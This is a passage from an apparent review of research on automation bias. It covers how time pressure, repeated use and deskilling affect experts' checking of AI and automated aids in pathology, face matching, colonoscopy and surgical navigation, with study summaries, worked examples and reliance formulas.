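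The pathology experiment mentioned earlier, in which wrong advice reversed a correct answer in 7% of cases, also tested time pressure. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues reported the first results in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), and Aubreville and the same team published a fuller analysis in 2026. Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, and 15 had more than 15 years of experience.

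The participants estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation when the sample contains too few tumor cells. The participants first worked without AI. Two weeks later, they used a real AI system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on many of the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

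An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least that share of tumor cells. In the 560 estimates made with the AI, participants followed it from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times. Of these 38 reversals, 19 happened with the countdown and 19 without it, out of 280 estimates in each condition. The countdown had no visible effect on how often these reversals happened, but with so few of them, it could have raised or lowered the true rate by about four percentage points.

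The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert's first answer was wrong. The rate of reversal must have been higher when the expert's first answer was correct and the AI's advice was wrong.

The reversed estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the deadline and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But the errors varied widely within each group of 19. The published spreads imply that the true average error under the deadline could be anywhere from 4 points lower to 21 points higher than without it, so chance could easily explain the difference.

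Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the errors grew because hurried experts relied more on the AI. They measured reliance as

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

where I is the expert's unaided estimate, A is the AI's estimate and F is the expert's final one. The result is 0 for someone who keeps the first estimate and 1 for someone who adopts the AI's. In the later analysis, the average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). An expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end at 29.6% with the first value and 30.8% with the second, so the effect is small. It also seems too small to explain the larger errors. In the reversed cases, reliance rose from 0.58 to 0.65, which would add at most 7 points to an error even if the expert and the AI had been 100 points apart. The observed increase was 8.4 points.

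This measure also counts inconsistency as reliance. Someone who ignores an AI estimate of 40% and says 20% in the first round and 10% in the second gets a score of 0.25, despite moving away from the AI's estimate. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, so the score could rise under a deadline even if nobody paid more attention to the AI. The later analysis also used a regression. Without the countdown, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had a weight of 0.41. With the countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The same objection applies to these weights, because a noisier first estimate predicts the final one less well.

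The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. The benefit was larger with the countdown, but not significantly. Rosbach and colleagues add that real deadlines in pathology come from the number of specimens waiting, not from a time limit on each one.

### A shorter look at two faces

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) removed the two-week gap by recording each unaided answer just before showing the advice. They recruited 129 people online, most or all of whom probably had no professional experience of the task, and showed them 78 pairs of photographs, each for two, five or ten seconds. Participants then said whether the photographs showed the same person, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer with no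 time limit. The researchers told them, accurately, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

| Viewing time | Correct before the advice | Correct after the advice | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The first column of results is derived from the published averages. The advice helped most after the shortest look, when people also changed their answers most often. Hua and colleagues conclude that time pressure increased reliance on the advice. An earlier version of the experiment, with faces that proved too easy, showed the same pattern but no statistically significant effects.

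However, people who make more mistakes will disagree with an accurate system more often, and so have more answers to change. Hua and colleagues mention this explanation, and their figures support it. Participants corrected about 44% of their initial mistakes after a two-second look, 45% after five seconds and 42% after ten. Viewing time hardly affected how readily they accepted a correction, and the shorter look mainly led them to make more mistakes that could be corrected.

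The results for wrong advice are less clear. Accuracy on the pairs that the system got wrong fell by 44% of its initial level when people had two seconds to view them, 45% with five seconds and 31% with ten. This fits the prediction that hurried people accept more of a machine's errors, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each viewing time. In another experiment, people managing unmanned vehicles had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice, and they caught fewer of its errors with the shorter limit. The lack of a significant difference in the face-matching experiment is therefore only weak evidence that deadlines don't make people accept more errors.

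The photographs had already disappeared when the advice arrived, so participants could compare it only with their memory. A second look therefore cannot explain any change of answer, but the experiment also did not test verification, which requires evidence to look at. Participants deferred most when they were unsure. When the system was wrong, they changed 33% of the answers they had called a guess and 7% of those they had called definite.

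### Stopping at the first acceptable answer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) kept all the evidence on the screen. Online participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and the rules linking symptoms to medicines. One medicine was best, another was acceptable but treated fewer symptoms, and the rest were wrong. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of the puzzles, the acceptable one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. An acceptable answer earned half a point, so the AI scored 0.70 on average.

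In the main experiment, some of the 316 participants saw a clock that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle. It turned red at zero, but they could keep working. The table compares participants who had no AI with those who saw the AI's recommendation from the start.

| | No clock | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the AI | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Score with the AI | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Time per puzzle with the AI | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
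| Gave the AI's answer when it was not the best | 41% | 59% |

The rise from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008) is stronger evidence than either previous experiment gave that time pressure makes people accept more bad advice. But the AI also raised the average score more with time pressure (0.23 points) than without it (0.11 points).

Under a deadline, people may accept more bad advice because they make fewer comparisons, stop as soon as an answer seems acceptable, or start from the machine's answer and adjust it too little. Hua and colleagues cite some evidence of the first, from a study in which people searched X-rays less when they were hurried and had an automated aid.

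The alien puzzles made it easy to stop checking too soon. A participant could trace the AI's recommendation through the rules, confirm that the medicine would work and submit it without looking for a better one. Touching a single landmark is a similarly partial check of a registration.

The published figures combine wrong recommendations with merely acceptable ones, so they can't show how much of the increase came from incomplete checks and how much from copying without checking. Separate figures would help distinguish the two, because people who check briefly should accept many of the acceptable medicines but few of the wrong ones, while people who copy should accept both equally often.

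Swaroop and colleagues favor anchoring, the explanation based on starting points. In this explanation, moving away from an initial answer takes effort and time, and a deadline cuts the adjustment short. They cite research by Rastogi and colleagues in which giving people more time reduced the influence of an AI recommendation. Their own experiment recorded answers and times but not what people looked at, so its results fit all three explanations.

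### Which answer comes first

If anchoring is the cause, a deadline should strengthen whichever answer people start from, including their own. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, and separately varied the time for observing the problem and the time for making the final decision. People generally kept their first answers, but were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time for the final decision. The effect of observation time depended on the task.

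This seems to contradict Swaroop and colleagues, whose participants followed the AI more when hurried. When participants saw the recommendation could explain the difference. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles, they saw it from the start and needed extra time to reject it, while Cao and colleagues' participants had already committed to an answer and needed extra time to change it. Swaroop and colleagues also tested a group who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. In that group, time pressure raised agreement with poor advice only from 36% to 44%, a change that could be due to chance.

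The face-matching results also fit this explanation. The deadline there shortened only the first look, which weakened people's own answers. They could then consider the advice for as long as they liked. But this explanation combines studies that used different tasks and machines. A direct test would give people the same problems and total time, and vary only whether their own answer or the machine's came first and which phase was short.

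If the explanation is right, time pressure will affect specialists differently. A surgeon usually sees the instrument's displayed position before testing it against the bone, so a deadline would make the surgeon more likely to rely on the display. A radiologist who searches unaided before turning on the marks already has an answer, and might dismiss correct marks under a deadline. Aubreville's team cite an experiment on another task in which people relied on an automated aid less when time was critical.

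### When a hurried person should rely more

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to find targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. They varied the time pressure and the aid's reliability. People under time pressure relied more on the aid, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. In this line of research, people with plenty of time often overruled a very reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. A follow-up suggested that hurrying people helps only when the target is hard to find.

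A table with invented numbers shows why reliability matters so much. In this example, a hurried person answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and would get 70% right alone, whether or not the machine is right. When the two disagree, the person follows the machine either 50% or 80% of the time.

| Advice | Cases | Right answers if the person follows half the time | Right answers if the person follows 80% of the time |
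|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine, advice correct | 900 | 765 | 846 |
| Good machine, advice wrong | 100 | 35 | 14 |
| **Good machine, total** | **1,000** | **800** | **860** |
| Poor machine, advice correct | 600 | 510 | 564 |
| Poor machine, advice wrong | 400 | 140 | 56 |
| **Poor machine, total** | **1,000** | **650** | **620** |

The totals follow a simple rule. If H is the hurried person's accuracy alone, M is the machine's accuracy and r is the share of disagreements in which the person follows the machine, then

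accuracy = H + r × (M − H)

Relying more on the machine therefore helps whenever it is more accurate than the hurried person, and a deadline can change which is more accurate. Someone who is right 80% of the time without a deadline should usually overrule a machine that is right 75% of the time, but should usually follow it if hurrying lowers their own accuracy to 70%.

A person who relies more on the good machine corrects 14 of its 100 errors instead of 35, but gets 81 more answers right where its advice was correct. Greater reliance is therefore better if all mistakes are equally harmful, but not if following a wrong output does about four times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. In spinal surgery, following a display that is one vertebra off could easily be that much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

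Under the same rule, a person who follows the machine equally often whether it is right or wrong can never be more accurate than the better of the two working alone, and with the good machine would do best by following it every time. To improve on the machine, a hurried checker has to reject wrong advice more often than right advice. If they accept 90% of the good machine's corrections, they have to reject at least 39% of the wrong advice that contradicts a correct answer.

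The face-matching participants averaged 78.9% final accuracy, far below the 92.3% the system achieved alone. The participants solving alien puzzles had a much weaker AI, and even under time pressure they scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for the AI. Swaroop and colleagues then split these participants in half by how often they followed poor advice. Under time pressure, only the half who followed it less often scored significantly higher than the AI. This split is partly circular, since following poor advice lowers the score, but the result held when the researchers sorted participants by the first half of the session and scored them on the second.

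### A spatial choice in twenty seconds

In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025), 32 volunteers wearing headsets inside a real building had 20 seconds to choose one of four virtual coffee machines. The best choice was the machine that would get them a coffee soonest, counting both the walk, at one meter per second, and the line, at 15 seconds per person. Some trials showed the machines on a flat map, and others used an overlay that showed them through the walls at their locations in the building. In half of the trials, a simulated AI also suggested a machine. Of every eight suggestions, five were the best choice, two were middling and one was the worst.

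Participants accepted more poor suggestions with the overlay than with the map. When they had the AI's advice, their median score was 0.70 with the overlay and 0.88 with the map, counting a middling choice as half a point. The AI alone would have scored 0.75. Without the AI, the medians were 0.66 and 0.88, so the overlay itself made the task harder. After interviewing the participants, Liu and colleagues attributed the extra reliance partly to misleading impressions of distance and to how realistic the overlay looked.

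Participants also ran out of time in 38 of 512 trials with the overlay and 17 of 512 with the map. The researchers excluded these trials, which probably makes the overlay look better than it was. Since all participants had the same time limit, the experiment can't show whether more time would have made them rely less on bad suggestions. The task differs from surgery because participants compared walking routes instead of judging whether an overlay lined up with something real. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that showing guidance in its true location makes it easier to check in a hurry.

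### Hurry that outlasts the deadline

Swaroop and colleagues had first tried a design in which each of 159 participants worked in four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without time pressure. Agreement with poor advice rose from 51% to 56% under time pressure, which was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people who had worked under time pressure kept up much the same pace after it was removed. This made the two conditions harder to compare, so the researchers assigned a separate group to each in the main experiment.

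Practice could explain some of the speed, since people get faster at puzzles as they solve more of them. But if hurried habits do persist, staff may not immediately return to checking as much as they did before when a hospital relaxes a tight schedule.

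## Studies of how checking changes with repeated use

Specialists use the same machine for years, so their habits have far longer to change than those of people in a short experiment. But if a hospital's radiologists catch fewer of the software's errors in their third year than in their first, the cause may be different patients, changes to the software or a heavier workload rather than less checking.

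### Four effects of a machine's help

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, get around this problem by comparing people with different histories at the same moment. In a simplified version of their notation, Y(past, now) is the average result on a given case. "Past" is 1 if people had the machine's help on every earlier case and 0 if they had it on none. "Now" is 1 if they have help on this case and 0 if they don't. The four effects are:

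global effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

immediate effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

habituation effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

skilling effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

The global effect compares people who have always had help with people who have never had it. The immediate effect is what help does for someone who gets it for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference between regular users and first-time users when both have help. These two effects add up to the global effect. The skilling effect compares regular users who have just lost the machine with people who never had it, so a negative value means using the machine has made people worse at working alone.

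Suppose that four groups of radiologists have each read 1,000 mammograms and now read the same new set. The figures are invented.

| Help on earlier cases | Help now | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 70% |
| None | Yes | 80% |
| All | Yes | 74% |
| All | No | 66% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 10 percentage points, but habituation reduces it by 6, leaving a global effect of 4. A one-day trial would measure about 10 points, and a hospital that bought the software on that evidence would eventually get less than half the benefit the trial measured. If the habituation effect were −12 instead of −6, every new user would still do better with the software on the first day, but regular users would find 68% of cancers, fewer than people who had never used it.

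A negative habituation effect may arise because people have come to follow the machine without thinking, or because they have become so tired of its false alarms that they ignore it even when it is right. These problems need opposite remedies, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing people to find out which one has occurred.

The benefit of a machine can also shrink without any habituation. If the hospital's patients change and their tumors become easier to see, the software might add only 4 points even for a first-time user, and the global effect would fall from 10 to 4. Distinguishing this from habituation requires a group of first-time users at the later date.

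### Trials that switch the machine on and off

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that help people make decisions, and only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behavior changes with exposure. One common design decides at random, for each patient, whether the doctor will see the machine's output. This makes the patients in the two conditions similar, but every doctor gets a mixture of aided and unaided cases, so no doctor has help all the time and soon every doctor has had some.

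In the example above, suppose that each radiologist has help on half of the cases, and that half the exposure produces half of each long-term effect. They would find 77% of the cancers with help and 68% without it. The trial would show a gain of 9 points, but the true global effect is 4. It would overestimate the software's benefit partly because the radiologists are only half habituated to it, and partly because they have already lost some of their skill at reading cases without help.

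The error can also go the other way. Wang and Baiocchi model people who follow the machine more often as they get used to it, but lose no skill. In a long trial, the difference between the measured and the true global effect approaches

−(1 − p) × (2m − 1) × b

where p is the share of cases with help, m is the machine's accuracy, and b is how much full exposure raises the rate at which people agree with the machine. With p = 0.5, m = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the trial underestimates the benefit by 8 points. In this model, growing deference is an advantage, because the machine is usually right and people follow it equally often when it is wrong. That describes blind deference better than it describes an expert's checks. In a second model, people lose faith in the machine each time they see it make a mistake, and the trial overestimates the benefit.

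Wang and Baiocchi would randomize doctors instead of cases. Some doctors would always have help, some would never have it, and others would start or stop at staggered times. This design can measure all four effects, but it needs many participants. In simulations of growing deference, it estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomization only with at least about 175 decision-makers when b was 0.2, and about 3,700 when b was 0.05. The experiments on spatial guidance described so far had at most a few dozen participants, apart from a few of the reading studies. The design also assumes that doctors don't influence one another, which is doubtful in a department where colleagues discuss the software.

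### Recording what people check

These effects concern results, which can stay good while checking declines, as long as the machine doesn't fail. To study checking itself, researchers need a record of what people looked at before they accepted the machine's answer.

Dietrich Manzey, who also worked on the stopping drill, obtained such records with colleagues in Berlin. Their participants supervised a simulated space capsule's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault. The readings that could confirm or contradict this diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds. The researchers had worked out which readings were needed to check each diagnosis, so they had the kind of independent standard that Moray and Inagaki had asked for.

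Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students on this task and divided them into four groups of 14. One group always worked without the aid. The other three each used a different version of it. The first version gave only a diagnosis, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third also carried out those actions once the participant approved them. The researchers told these three groups that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over three 40-minute blocks before getting one wrong.

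Participants opened 93.5% of the necessary readings on average, with no significant decline over the three blocks. They did open fewer useful but nonessential readings over the blocks. Manzey and colleagues interpret this as more efficient checking, since people dropped readings they didn't need, though a count of clicks alone could suggest growing complacency.

Checking was less complete when it took more work. People performed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, and 91.1% when they also had to operate part of the system and watch how it responded. The group whose aid carried out the repairs skipped the most steps on these harder checks. Most of its members still opened the readings but did not operate the system. A surgeon might similarly keep touching the nearest landmark after they have stopped repeating the scan.

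Even a complete check can fail to catch a wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 accepted its wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

The logs show that people who caught the error and people who missed it had spent about the same time on each reading before the failure. When the readings contradicted the diagnosis, those who caught the error slowed down, while the others moved on at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness. A surgeon who touches a landmark and glances at the screen could miss a mismatch in the same way.

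The time difference doesn't prove that inattention caused the error. People spend longer on a reading once they realize something is wrong, so noticing the contradiction could have caused the slowing. Some people may also have seen the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway, which is why the researchers ran a second experiment.

In this experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each of 88 students had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it, six of them without opening everything they needed. Of the five who had opened everything, four could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of those remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis, and he could give no clear reason for accepting it. Among the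 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

Five people are very few, and they may have misremembered the reading to fit the diagnosis they had accepted. Still, the result supports the attentional account better than the idea that people weigh the evidence and decide to trust the machine. Most of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis either never displayed the contrary evidence or apparently did not take it in.

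### How one failure changes later checks

The second experiment also tested whether a long run of correct answers makes people careless. Half of the students saw five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and half saw 20. In each half, some also saw the aid make a mistake at the start.

| Correct diagnoses before the final error | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 accepted the error | 0 of 22 |
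| 20 | 3 of 22 accepted the error | 2 of 22 |

Nine of the 44 people who had not seen the aid fail early accepted the final error, compared with two of the 44 who had. In the longer sessions, people who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, while the others opened 92.0%. Those who had seen the failure did not take significantly longer over their checks.

The number of correct diagnoses made no detectable difference. Six of 44 people accepted the error after five correct diagnoses, and five of 44 did so after 20. With groups this small, the longer run could have raised the true acceptance rate by about 11 percentage points or lowered it by 16, so the experiment doesn't rule out a gradual decline in checking. Two hours is also very short compared with a career. But the result does not support the prediction that every success makes the next check less likely.

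People's trust ratings for the aid fell sharply after the early failure and recovered over the next 20 or so correct diagnoses, but their checking stayed nearly complete. Surveying surgeons about how much they trust their navigation system could therefore miss a lasting change in how they use it.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied a different failure, in which the aid raised no alarm when a fault occurred. They warned 23 engineering students that this could happen. About half of the students also experienced it in training, when the aid missed two of ten faults. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice the tenth fault before it became critical, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training.

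Three faults later, the aid missed another one. In the warning-only group, 22% of the students failed to notice it, close to the other group's rate, which was again 18%. If this fault had simply been easier to spot, the other group should have improved too. So a single bad experience with the aid seems to have helped students notice its misses when the warning had not. However, each rate is based on only about ten people.

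After experiencing missed alarms, students watched for more of them, but the experience had no detectable effect on how they checked diagnoses. When the next fault set off the alarm as usual but the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, 74% of all the students accepted it. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the team with the opposite pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely while the alarm was silent.

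This can be sensible when the machine's functions fail independently. A surgeon who discovers that a drill guide is bent has learned little about the registration. But the surgeon could then check the instruments carefully for months and still miss the next failure, because it comes from a slipped frame.

Manzey and colleagues report that the share of people who accepted a wrong diagnosis in their earlier experiments ranged from 21% to 75%. In the 2008 experiment on missed alarms, people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had checked only 49% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 89% for those who caught it. These levels did not change significantly over the nine faults before the first missed alarm, so much of the difference between careful and careless people was present from the start of the test and did not develop through repeated use.

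### What happens when the machine is taken away

The first life-support experiment ended with a block in which everyone worked without the aid. The students, including those who had spent two hours with the aid, diagnosed faults faster than at the start and no less accurately. The only sign of lost skill was in controlling the system by hand. Groups whose aid had left this work to them got better at keeping the oxygen level within its target range, while the group whose aid had done it for them got slightly worse.

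The skills that suffered were the ones the machine had taken over, which fits Bainbridge's argument that unused skills deteriorate. But these students had learned the task only the day before, so they may have failed to develop a skill through practice rather than lost one they already had. The best-known evidence for the loss of an established skill comes from colonoscopy.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers before and after the centers introduced software that marks polyps, looking only at colonoscopies performed without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5,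 so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The researchers could not compare the doctors with others who had never used the software, so the fall is a change over time and not the skilling effect that Wang and Baiocchi define. The patients may have been healthier in the later months, or something else may have changed at the centers. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured. The odds ratio for finding an adenoma after the software's introduction, compared with before it, was 0.73 from the raw counts and 0.69 after adjustment. Unmeasured differences could still account for some or all of the fall.

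Even if the fall was real, its cause is uncertain. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what a polyp looks like. The doctors may instead have started searching less thoroughly while the software was on, and continued to do so when it was off. Such a habit would harm patients just as much as a loss of skill, but might be much easier to reverse.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Across a total of 5,013 examinations, they recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

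| | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was significantly better or worse after losing it than before getting it. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the odds ratio for the less experienced group was 1.03, which is almost no change. The group's unadjusted rate makes it look as if they kept more than half of their gain, because three of the seven doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. Those three had found polyps less often than most of the others from the start, so the group's rate rose when fewer of their examinations were included.

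The Norwegian result weakens the case for a large loss of skill but doesn't rule out a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28% to about 23%. The Polish interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89, so an odds ratio of 0.8, for example, falls within both.

The studies could also differ because the experienced Norwegian doctors may not have come to depend on the software, which made no significant difference to them even while it was on. They used it for about 180 examinations each. The less experienced doctors used it for about 90 each, and on average their last phase came 17 months after their first. They might have improved over those months without the software, which could have hidden a loss. Like the Polish study, this one had no group that never used the software.

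Training with computer-aided detection may even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with such software performed better in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so a difference in talent between one or two of them could explain the result.

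Surgeons have raised the same concern, but with less evidence. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, argue that trainees are most at risk, because a resident who always sees the machine's plan first may become good at verifying plans without learning to produce them. With spatial guidance, someone who has never planned a screw's path by hand may still be able to check whether the pointer lands on the right bone, but would have trouble noticing that the planned path is poor. Vaishya and Vaish offer no new data, and the search in *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill, the Polish one. Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, describe the loss of manual skill through AI as plausible in heart surgery but not yet established.

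### Less effort, less skill or justified trust

A specialist who catches fewer of a machine's errors than before may be making less effort or may have become less able to spot them. The machine may also have become so reliable that checking it often is no longer worthwhile. These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens after the specialist sees the machine fail for the first time.

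| Explanation | Checks after the failure | Errors the checks catch | Work without the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less effort | Increase at once | Increase at once | As good as before, if the person tries |
| Less skill | May increase | Increase only with practice | Worse |
| Justified trust | Increase only if the failure changes the estimated error rate enough | Increase with the number of checks | As good as before |

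The prediction for justified trust depends on the machine's record. A simple way to estimate an error rate from experience is

estimated error rate = (errors seen + 1) / (cases seen + 2)

The earlier example assumed that a check finds 30% of errors and that an error is 500 times as bad as the effort of checking, which makes checking worthwhile when the error rate is above 0.67%. A surgeon who has seen 200 correct registrations and no errors would estimate the rate at 0.50% and could reasonably skip the check. One failure would raise the estimate to 0.99%, so the surgeon should start checking again and continue for about 100 more correct registrations. After 2,000 correct registrations, one failure would raise the estimate only from 0.05% to 0.10%, and the surgeon could reasonably keep skipping the check.

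The calculation leaves out errors the surgeon missed and treats failures as unrelated. If someone has just bumped the frame, the chance of an error in the rest of that operation is much higher than the long-run average.

The recovery in Bahner and colleagues' experiment fits declining or insufficient effort better than a lack of skill. Most of the students who missed the first silent fault caught the next one, though they had little time to learn anything new in between. Justified trust is harder to rule out, because they had seen only 19 correctly handled faults before the first miss, and an error after such a short record should make anyone more careful. The same reasoning can explain why people in the second life-support experiment kept checking after their trust had recovered, since the formula still gives an error rate of nearly 9% after one error and 20 correct diagnoses.

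The fall in the Polish colonoscopy results could be due to lower skill, less thorough searching, or a change unrelated to the software. Justified trust cannot explain it, because the doctors had no machine output to rely on in those examinations. Researchers could distinguish lower skill from less thorough searching by showing the doctors recorded examinations and giving them a strong reason to find every polyp. Doctors who had only become less thorough should then do as well as colleagues who had never used the software.

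Researchers can't easily make these distinctions from hospital records. Suppose a radiologist agrees with the software in 85% of cases in January and 92% in December, and reads each image a little faster. The radiologist might have stopped checking or learned from the software to recognize a kind of tumor they used to miss, or the manufacturer may have released a better version. Researchers would need to look separately at cases where later tests proved the software wrong. If agreement rose as much on those cases as on the others, that would suggest deference rather than learning.

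The predictions about a first failure also all assume that the person notices it. The students in Berlin noticed failures quickly, because the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair and a missed fault soon became critical. If the software and the doctor both overlook a polyp during a colonoscopy, nothing reveals the miss that day, so the doctor may never have a reason to search more carefully.

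## Surveys, routine practice and incident reports

Hospitals have no list of their machines' errors to compare with the errors their staff caught. To learn how experts check in ordinary work, researchers have to ask the experts, count the errors that routine checks find, or work backward from patients' outcomes and accident reports.

### What surgeons say about their own checking

*Image-guided navigation* (Manzey, Röttger and colleagues, 2009) and *Automation in Surgery* (Bahner-Heyne, Roettger and colleagues, 2009) reported a survey of German surgeons who used navigation. The team, which also ran the life-support experiments, sent the clinical heads of each of 292 hospitals five questionnaires to pass on to experienced users. In total, 213 surgeons at 94 hospitals replied. They thought back over their last five navigated operations and rated how much they agreed with statements about the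 system on a five-point scale.

| Answer | Surgeons |
|---|---|
| Do not usually recheck the system during longer operations | 42 (about 20%) |
| Do not usually check it before critical steps | 7 (3%) |
| Doubt that they would quickly notice a malfunction | 10 (5%) |
| Would follow the system if it conflicted with their own assessment | 15 (7%) |

The 20% figure is the survey's main sign of overreliance, though it probably overstates the problem. Bahner-Heyne and colleagues describe these 42 surgeons as doing no further checks after calibrating the system. But only seven surgeons in the whole sample denied checking before critical steps, so at least 35 of the 42 said they do check then. A surgeon who skips routine rechecks but tests the display before drilling next to an artery may be sampling the machine sensibly, in Moray and Inagaki's terms.

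Surgeons may say they check more often than they do, since few people like to admit skipping a safety step. Department heads also chose who received the questionnaire, and fewer than four in ten hospitals replied. All the respondents were regular users of navigation, so the survey leaves out surgeons who gave it up after seeing it fail. Bahner-Heyne and colleagues treat the answers as only a first screening for problems.

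The surgeons' confidence that they would notice a malfunction is weak evidence that they would, because it rests on the malfunctions they have noticed. In the overlay test described earlier, the median participant missed about a fifth of the bad alignments even with the easiest landmark. The answers of the 15 surgeons who would follow the system are also hard to interpret, because the question did not distinguish a vague feeling of being in the wrong place from a pointer that visibly rests 4 mm off the bone. Deferring to the system could be reasonable in the first case but would be dangerous in the second.

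The surgeons reported that navigation did not change their overall workload, but that it reduced effort and frustration while increasing mental demand and time pressure. If so, the system adds to the time pressure that makes its guidance harder to check.

A later British survey asked about a simpler check, making sure that the surgeon is operating on the right vertebra. In *Intraoperative practices to prevent wrong-level spine surgery*, 63 of 105 spine surgeons said they checked before the incision, 40 rechecked during the operation before removing tissue or inserting screws, and two checked before closing the wound. These answers add up to 105, which suggests that each surgeon gave only one, so the survey doesn't show that the 65 who gave other answers never recheck during the operation. The response rate was 27%, and the survey did not ask about navigation.

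### How often a check finds something

Some surgical teams write rechecks into their procedures. *Electromagnetic navigation-guided TOES for parapharyngeal tumors* describes operations on tumors deep beside the throat, close to the carotid artery. The team repeats the registration until the system reports a target registration error steadily below 2.5 mm, then does a mandatory two-stage accuracy check before removing any tumor. The extra check is important because the reported error, like the fiducial error, doesn't show the true error at the tumor.

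In *CBCT‐based navigation system for open liver surgery*, surgeons used a tracked pointer to touch landmarks, such as the forks of blood vessels, and compared their positions with the display throughout the removal of the tumor. The liver moves and changes shape during surgery, so a single check at the start would soon be out of date. Both papers describe what a research team set out to do, which may be more than surgeons do routinely.

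*Augmented Reality to Compensate for Navigation Inaccuracies* reports what one surgeon's checks found in a series of 293 consecutive brain operations in Marburg, Germany, between December 2018 and September 2022. The operating microscope projected structures from the scan onto the surgeon's view of the patient. After opening the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, the surgeon checked whether the projection of a prominent blood vessel lay on top of the real one. If it didn't, the surgeon shifted or rotated the projection until the two matched, then tested the new alignment with a pointer. The surgeon also compared the edges of the skull opening in this way where suitable images existed, and compared the surface of the brain when there were no usable images of the vessels.

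| Structure compared | Usable checks | Mismatches | Average correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone | 85 | 2 (2.4%) | 6.3 mm |
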